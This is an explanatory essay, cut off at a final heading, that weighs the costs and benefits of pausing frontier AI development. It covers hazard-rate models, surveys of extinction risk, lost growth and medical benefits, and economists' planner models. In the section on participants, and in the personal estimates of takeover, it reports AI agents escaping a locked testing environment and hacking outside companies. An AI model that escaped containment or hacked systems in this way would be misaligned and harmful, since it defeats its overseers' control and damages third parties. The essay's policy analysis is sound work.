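# The costs and benefits of pausing frontier AI development, and the effects of calling for a pause

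## What a pause is and what has to be compared

A pause on frontier AI development is a temporary halt to work that makes the most capable general-purpose AI models more capable. Existing models may stay in use during the pause. People who favour a pause mostly want to give researchers time to learn how to keep advanced systems under human control, and governments time to work out how to oversee them. They mainly fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who oppose a pause argue that it would delay new medicines and economic growth, that some people would die who would otherwise have lived to benefit, and that a less careful company or country may take the lead.

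Public calls for restraint began in earnest in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on AI that significantly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November he outlined legislation to that end in *We Must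 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These proposals differ considerably, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

### Pauses, pacing, conditional halts and bans

Pacing means deliberately slowing the rise in capability without stopping it. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in the November essay he calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. But *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, counts a temporary pause as the simplest of four ways to pace. So someone who supports "pacing the frontier" may or may not support a pause.

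A conditional halt begins only when something triggers it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include one. It set out capability levels, the safeguards that each level required, and a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a version for several developers, triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A conditional halt has few drawbacks if nothing triggers it, but it protects nobody if the tests miss the danger or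 the company abandons its commitment.

A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, so it gives up the benefits of more advanced AI, which a pause only postpones. Few proposals are permanent bans in this sense. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would lift its prohibition once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. However, a prohibition is permanent in practice if its conditions can never be met, and Bostrom warns that a moratorium presented as brief could become a lasting ban without anyone formally deciding on one.

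### Scope, length, participants and exit

The costs and benefits of a pause can vary widely depending on what it stops. A halt to training prevents companies from building stronger models, whereas a halt to release alone would still let them build such models and use them for their own research. This matters a great deal now that AI systems help to build their successors. The AI Futures Project therefore wants its pause to cover internal models too, and suggests that the government could require companies to spend all their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI) on serving outside customers. That rule would still allow a little progress, since companies might stockpile training data beforehand and engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

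Bostrom would put the halt much later, after developers have the capacity to build human-level AI but before they deploy it fully. Researchers would then have the actual system to study. *Pause For Thought* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly distinguishes a "simple" pause from a "surgical" one that takes timing into account, arguing that safety research benefits from having advanced models to experiment on. The benefit of each month of pause therefore depends on when it falls.

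How long a pause can last often depends on who takes part. OpenAI halted its model training in July 2026 after its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that pauses alone uses up its lead, the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and methods. On that estimate, a national pause can last about a year, while an international one could last several years and possibly decades.

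Finally, a pause needs a way to end, which can be a set date, a safety test being passed, or a rival catching up. The table compares several proposals.

| Proposal | What stops | Who stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | The passing of at least six months |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, plus public buy-in |
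| AI Futures Project, stopgap pause | All gains in frontier capability, including internal models | US companies | New rules under which training can resume |
| Anthropic's former policy, as described by Semafor | Training beyond a capability threshold | Anthropic | Certainty that the AI would be safe |
| Bostrom, leader "burning" its lead | The leader's advance, once human-level AI is possible | One developer | A competitor catching up |

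### The basic comparison

The value of a pause is a difference between two quantities:

value of the pause = expected value with the pause − expected value in the counterfactual

An expected value is the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. The counterfactual is what would happen without the pause.

Much of the disagreement about pausing is about what to compare it with. Bostrom argues that declining to build AI is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and other threats to humanity persist. He describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories". Critics of pausing can also use the wrong comparison, by assuming that without a formal pause every company would develop AI as fast as it could. Some companies might have slowed down anyway, for instance after an accident, and caution that would have happened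 anyway is not a benefit of a pause. Stopping one developer also has little benefit if another would build the same system a few months later.

Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on a small difference in how much it reduces risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a good future is worth 100 units and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so the expected value is 90. A one-year pause loses 1 unit in delayed benefits, but research done in that year lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent. The expected value is then 92 − 1 = 91, which is 1 unit better than not pausing. If the research lowers the chance only to 9.5 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the expected value is 90.5 − 1 = 89.5, which is half a unit worse than not pausing.

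In this example, the pause is worthwhile if it removes more than one percentage point of risk, whatever the starting level. Two people who put the danger at 10 per cent and 50 per cent could therefore agree on whether to pause, provided they agreed on how many points a year of work would remove. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about pausing because they disagree about the other inputs. Someone who counts the lives of future generations will value a good future far more relative to a year's delay, so a much smaller cut in risk will be enough to justify the pause.

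### Hazard rates, and two kinds of danger

The example treats the danger as a single number, but a pause changes when people face danger as well as how much of it they face. To keep track of both, economists use a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards have the convenient property that they add up over time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of pacing, gives a simple case. A hazard of 0.01 a month for twelve months makes a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over the year is then

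1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent.

The answer is slightly less than 12 per cent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the monthly risks can't simply be added. The difference hardly matters when the risk is low, but it does when the risk is high. For example, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.386, and halving H lowers the probability to 50 per cent, not 37.5.

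Danger also comes in two kinds, which Bostrom distinguished in *Superintelligence* (2014). State hazard builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the example of asteroid strikes, where each year without a defence adds another chance of being hit. Step hazard comes from making a risky transition, and McAleese's example is creating the first superintelligence. Gan applies the same idea to a series of ever stronger models. A model already in use carries state hazard, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, carries step hazard. Gan considers many small steps instead of McAleese's single big one, so step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not on how quickly.

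Slowing down slightly increases the total hazard if nobody learns anything in the meantime. The same steps are spread over more months, so the step hazard stays the same and the state hazard grows. A pause suspends step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard from existing models continues, and developers still have the same steps to take when they resume.

Safety research is what can turn the sum around. In Gan's model the hazard in any month is

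(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the hazard for each unit of capability gained, speed is the capability gained that month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge built up so far. As S grows, it shrinks both kinds of hazard in proportion, for the current model and for every later one.

Gan works through an example in which capability climbs rapidly over 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A twelve-month pause at the start of the climb adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the models in use at that point are still comparatively weak. The safety knowledge gained during the pause cuts the hazard of the later climb from 1.386 to 0.493. The new total is about 0.511, which means a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the pause had produced no safety knowledge, the chance would be just over 75 per cent, slightly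 higher than without a pause.

The 75 and 40 per cent figures are both illustrative judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research at the level that makes the arithmetic come out at 40. Nobody has measured that productivity in units of hazard. The fall from 75 to 40 per cent is therefore not evidence that a pause would work this well, but the exercise does show which unknown affects the result most.

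### Why calling for a pause is a separate question

Everything so far concerns a pause that actually happens. A person deciding whether to sign a letter or make a speech faces a different calculation, because the speech is not the pause. Roughly,

value of a call = (change in the chance of a pause) × (value of the pause that results) + side effects

In the favourable version of the earlier example, the pause was worth 1 unit. A campaign that raised the chance of such a pause from 5 to 10 per cent would be worth 0.05 units before counting its side effects. Even fairly small side effects, good or bad, could easily be larger than that.

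Bostrom lists several possible effects of calling for a pause. If the calls are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility, and fewer people may listen to later warnings. Talk of a pause can also draw attention to the technology's strategic importance and so intensify competition between countries, or provoke AI companies into uniting and playing down the risk. But even a failed campaign might increase funding for safety research, which can look like the moderate alternative. Bostrom presents these as plausible mechanisms and does not try to measure them.

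A call for a pause may not produce the pause that campaigners described. Bostrom raises the possibility that a call for a well-designed halt ends in poorly designed regulation, which adds paperwork and slows useful applications without reducing the serious dangers. The middle term of the formula should therefore be the value of the policy that the call makes more likely, which may be a good deal worse than the one in the letter.

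People can also make a worthwhile call without wanting a pause, at least for now. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the July 2026 statement calls for preparation, not a change in the present pace of development. Its signatories want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down. That option can be worth creating even if nobody ever uses it. Its value depends on how likely it is to be needed and on whether anyone could build the tools in time once the need became obvious.

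## Estimates of the danger and of the benefits forgone

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there has never been one, or observe the benefits of models that don't exist yet. The estimates of both are therefore mostly judgments, which researchers have collected through surveys, forecasting tournaments and expert panels. These estimates vary enormously because researchers have asked different people different questions.

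### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, according to its *FAQ*, it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, took part. One version of the extinction question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Respondents randomly assigned other versions gave medians of 5 or 10 per cent.

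People who fear AI may have been keener to take part. The Harvard event shows how large such an effect can be. Its audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and their median answer beforehand was between 40 and 60 per cent. AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by describing the survey's topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence against a large selection effect, but it also means that the estimates probably rest on little careful analysis.

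Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also object to the question itself, arguing that preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threats were not the main concern, as UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* AI Impacts points out that only 4 per cent of the people contacted for that survey responded. In any case, the two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about an existing problem such as misinformation.

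The 2023 answers are also old for this field, although *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses them as its benchmark. It put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the models typically answered about 10 per cent. This is weak evidence about the danger, since the models learned from human writing that includes many such estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of human researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but that is a view about policy and can't be converted into a probability.

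### Forecasters and expert panels

People who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects, so several studies have compared experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. These figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers' reading material on AI may have influenced the answers, because it listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5 per cent.

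The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that tested whether argument could bring the two sides together. It involved 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The project defined catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse in population or economic output lasting at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled over a large and prosperous human population would not have counted.

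Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked the panel in May and June about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, under different scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table compares the panel's answers with the earlier results.

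| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment by AI, at any time | 5% |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% |
| Concerned group, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
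| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging a pause, because they compare two possible futures instead of giving a single level of danger. They differ by 8 percentage points. A one-year pause can't be assumed to reduce the danger by that much, because it might only delay the rapid scenario by a year, whereas in the slow scenario AI is still only an assistant in 2030. The panellists did give a reason to think that speed itself matters: faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

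Experts and superforecasters differ far less about smaller disasters. The median expert on the panel gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Some of their disagreement about larger disasters is over whether a disaster would keep growing, since some forecasters expected early warning events to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

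There are also signs that the panel underestimates how fast AI will develop. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in April and May to predict the longest software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasts that specify the pace of progress partly avoid this problem, because someone who considers rapid progress nearly certain can use the 10 per cent figure and ignore the 2 per cent one.

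### Personal estimates

Individual researchers have given much higher numbers, especially since September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his estimate and two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously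 high".

Older estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from less than 0.01 per cent, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The list puts Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent and the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46 per cent. Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November he thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

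Averaging these figures makes little sense because some refer to extinction, others to any catastrophic outcome, and many have no time limit. Journalists are also more likely to report on researchers who are alarmed than on those who aren't. Williams's figure is unusual in being an estimate of the danger without a slowdown. Working out the benefit of a slowdown requires both that figure and Williams's estimate with a slowdown in place. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

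### Growth, and the price of a year's delay

Estimates of the economic benefits are just as far apart. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year, while official and private forecasts for the medium run are typically 2.0 per cent. Experts expected annual growth to reach around 4 per cent by 2050 if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

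Karger and colleagues review much lower and much higher estimates by other economists. Daron Acemoglu finds that realistic near-term adoption adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most tasks that AI can currently affect have low value or are hard to automate reliably. Anton Korinek models an economy in which AI outperforms most workers, and finds that productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year. Growth this fast is possible in theory if AI automates research as well as production, since new ideas then raise output, which funds more machines, which produce more ideas.

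Converting growth into the cost of a delay requires the size of the economy. Gilson (2026), reporting on work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, puts 1 per cent of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so GDP is about $31 trillion. Suppose that AI permanently raises growth above 2 per cent, and that a pause postpones this by one year. The loss of output in the first year is then

loss = GDP × (growth with AI − growth without AI)

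With Acemoglu's estimate, that is $31 trillion × 0.07 per cent, or about $22 billion. With Korinek's, it is $31 trillion × (18 − 2) per cent, or about $5 trillion. In this simple case the economy never makes up the lost year, so the loss recurs every year and grows with output. The table adds up the losses over the first ten years without discounting later ones, and it treats productivity growth as GDP growth.

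| Estimate | Growth with AI | Loss in the first year | Loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Acemoglu) | 2.07% | $22 billion | $240 billion |
| Middle (experts' forecast for rapid progress) | 4% | $620 billion | $7.4 trillion |
| High (Korinek) | 18% | $5 trillion | $117 trillion |

The cost of the same one-year pause thus varies by a factor of more than 200 in the first year alone. The middle row probably overstates the near-term loss, because the experts expected growth to reach 4 per cent only by 2050. Watching AI improve won't necessarily settle the question. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

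### Medicine

The expert panel also forecast medical progress under slow and rapid AI development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 years with rapid progress.

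If a pause delayed the entire gain on these three diseases by one year, it would cause about 1.15 million extra deaths by 2050. Each year would bring the benefit that the previous year would otherwise have had, so the annual shortfalls add up to the full yearly benefit reached by 2050, however unevenly it builds up. The 1.15 million figure leaves out cancer, heart disease and everything else that AI might help to treat. But many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high.

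Amodei is far more optimistic, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. About 62 million people die every year, mostly from disease, so if the cures reached everyone, a year's delay could lead to tens of millions of deaths. Yet Amodei also argues for slowing down, because an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. A high estimate of the benefits is not enough to rule out slowing down, since a catastrophe would destroy those benefits too.

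### Benefits that a pause leaves in place

Many of the gains counted as lost in these estimates don't depend on models that a pause would delay. Acemoglu's estimate concerns near-term adoption of AI, much of which could go ahead during a pause that left existing models in use. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose work Karger and colleagues also review, estimate that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. They start from the tasks that GPT-4, released in 2023, could perform with suitable software around it. Businesses often take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology, so existing models could keep raising output throughout a pause of a year or two.

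The expert panel's forecasts of what AI is worth to its users can be used to roughly separate the two kinds of benefit. The median expert predicted that American chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, or $5,400 a year. Users would keep that value during a pause. With rapid progress, the experts expected the figure to reach $1,500 a month in 2030, or about $18,000 a year. If new models accounted for the entire increase, a one-year delay would cost the average user about $12,600 in total by 2030. The true loss would probably be smaller, because people would keep finding new uses for the models they already had. A minority of heavy users also raises the average.

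The AI Futures Project's idea of making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers could make existing models cheaper, which would offset some of the loss. Money may also be a poor measure of what people would miss. The panel expected global life satisfaction to rise only from 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, with little difference between slow and rapid AI progress.

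### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

One could object that numbers this uncertain should not go into an expected-value calculation. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think that its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable. Some respondents may have written 5 per cent to mean "unlikely", when their considered view was closer to one in a million. The choice of input can also decide the result. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a pause was worthwhile if it removed more than one percentage point of risk. For someone who puts the danger at 20 per cent, a pause would have to cut it by more than a twentieth, but for someone who puts it at 0.12 per cent, no pause could be worthwhile, however much it advanced safety research.

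Several other decision rules are meant to need less information. The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act against the possible risk of extinction from AI. This is a good argument against waiting for proof, but it is less helpful for choosing a policy, because a state could meet a duty to act with inspections, a pause or a ban. Pausing can also cause irreversible harm, most obviously to people who die of diseases that AI might have cured, so a strict version of the principle could count against a pause too.

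Under a cost-effectiveness rule, regulators set a limit on acceptable risk and choose the cheapest policy that stays below it. One advantage is that they don't have to put a price on human extinction. But they still have to decide what the limit should be, and they need an estimate of the danger to know whether a policy meets it.

Worst-case rules go further and ignore probabilities. The simplest, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can't settle whether to pause, because extinction is possible either way. Minimax regret instead measures how far each option could fall short of the best alternative, and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. Suppose again that a good future is worth 100 units and a pause reduces that by 1. If a pause would have prevented a catastrophe, failing to pause loses 99 units. If there was never any danger, pausing loses 1. The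 rule therefore favours a pause, but it would do so even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. Keeping it from endorsing precautions against every imaginable disaster requires deciding which dangers are realistic, which is a judgment about probability.

AI Impacts makes a similar point in defence of its survey: "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future". A government that rejects the pause in the example is acting as if the pause would remove less than one percentage point of risk, even if no official has written that number down. Stating the guess at least lets others challenge it. This argument seems right, although it justifies using rough estimates, not treating 5 per cent as a measurement. A sensible way to use such estimates is to ask how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile, and then whether the evidence can rule out a risk that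 high.

Jones reasons similarly. Gilson quotes Jones as saying that "even if the probability is 1%", large and costly precautions make sense, because human life is so valuable. But that is true only if the precautions work. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, its timing and the effectiveness of spending to reduce it. In about a third of them, the best amount to spend was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because the spending achieved nothing.

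## Economic models that weigh growth against survival

Economists combine estimates of danger and growth by asking what a social planner would choose. The planner is an imaginary decision-maker who can permit or stop AI development and wants to maximize the population's total welfare. Rivalry between companies and countries makes the real decision much harder, but the exercise helps show which assumptions would make faster growth worth a chance of extinction.

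### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow quickly but might end humanity for as long as it runs. The planner chooses the number of years, T, to run it. Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here δ is the annual hazard rate of extinction, so e^(−δT) is the chance that humanity survives T years of AI. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at the rate g, reaching c₀e^(gT) when the planner switches the AI off. u gives a person's utility, or well-being, from a year of consumption, and death has a utility of zero. N is the population, and ρ is the discount rate, the annual rate at which the weight given to future welfare falls. Dividing a constant yearly amount by ρ gives its total discounted value over the whole future. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and consumption then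 stays the same forever.

Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption in proportion to g, but adds a chance δ of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. N and ρ drop out because they scale the gains and losses equally. For the United States, Jones's working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) puts a year of life at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000, so v is currently about 6.

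Suppose that AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Then g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the planner never runs the AI. As Jones says, both risk figures are completely made up.

How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones measures it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them. When γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and when γ is 3, to an eighth. The utility function is

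u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

where ū is a constant that makes v equal 6 at today's consumption. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, then ū is 7 and v(c) = 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years. If γ is 1, v(c) = 6 + log c, which reaches 10 only after a 55-fold rise. The table shows the results for a 1 per cent annual risk.

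| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

### Why longer lives matter more than higher incomes

In the fuller model in the working paper, the planner must either adopt AI permanently or reject it permanently. All the danger comes at the moment of adoption, and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year even without AI. The highest risk worth taking is

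cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if humanity survives)

Jones calculates this for AI that brings 10 per cent growth and for a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite. In each case, AI may also cut the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
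|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk when γ is 2 or more, because utility then has a ceiling. With γ at 2, an average American has a utility of 6 today, and the ceiling is 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the planner would accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction to reach that ceiling. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it anyway, which halves the maximum acceptable risk to one in 14, or 7.1 per cent.

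The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, because each extra year alive adds a full year of utility. Jones's formula adds the death rate to the discount rate, and halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 to 1.5 per cent. A constant stream of welfare is then worth a third more (1/0.015 instead of 1/0.02). A planner would accept up to a 25 per cent risk of extinction for that gain alone, which is why the cutoffs in the last two columns barely fall as γ goes from 2 to 3.

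Part of this gain goes to people who would not otherwise exist. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much the planner values additional people. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a 2024 blog post by harsimony, includes a variation in which AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The planner accepts a 52 per cent risk of extinction if each additional person counts fully, but only 8 per cent in a version where each additional person counts for less than the one before. Bostrom avoids the problem by considering only the life expectancy of people now alive.

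Giving more weight to the future doesn't always make the planner more cautious either. When Jones lowers the discount rate, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if lifespans double.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will develop AI and asks what making it safer is worth. The calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a society spends to prevent one expected death. Economists infer it from what people pay for small cuts in risk. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of about $10 million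 or more. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests people might reasonably pay 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year to avoid it. By comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP while limiting deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

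People would pay the full $100,000 only if the spending removed the whole risk. In his baseline case, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 per cent risk, and that spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. He finds it best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives answers from 5.9 per cent, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 per cent, if the planner also cares about as many future people as are alive today. The average over his 10 million simulations is 8.1 per cent. Gilson reports that Jones has since recommended spending at least 1 per cent of US GDP.

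But the baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The equations in the March 2025 draft appear to measure the benefit in years of consumption and the cost in ten-year periods, which makes safety spending look ten times cheaper than it is. With both in the same units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent, or at a lower level if safety research works better than Jones assumes. Large spending can therefore still make sense for someone who accepts AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent, but the argument that a 1 per cent risk justifies it looks much weaker.

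The value of a statistical life also gives a rough test of whether a pause is worthwhile. Reducing the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $34 trillion in total. In the middle estimate from the previous section, a year's delay costs $7.4 trillion over ten years, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.22 percentage points to break even. With Korinek's much faster growth, the delay costs $117 trillion and would have to reduce the risk by about 3.4 points. Counting medical advances would raise these thresholds, and counting lives outside the United States would lower them.

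### The scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)*

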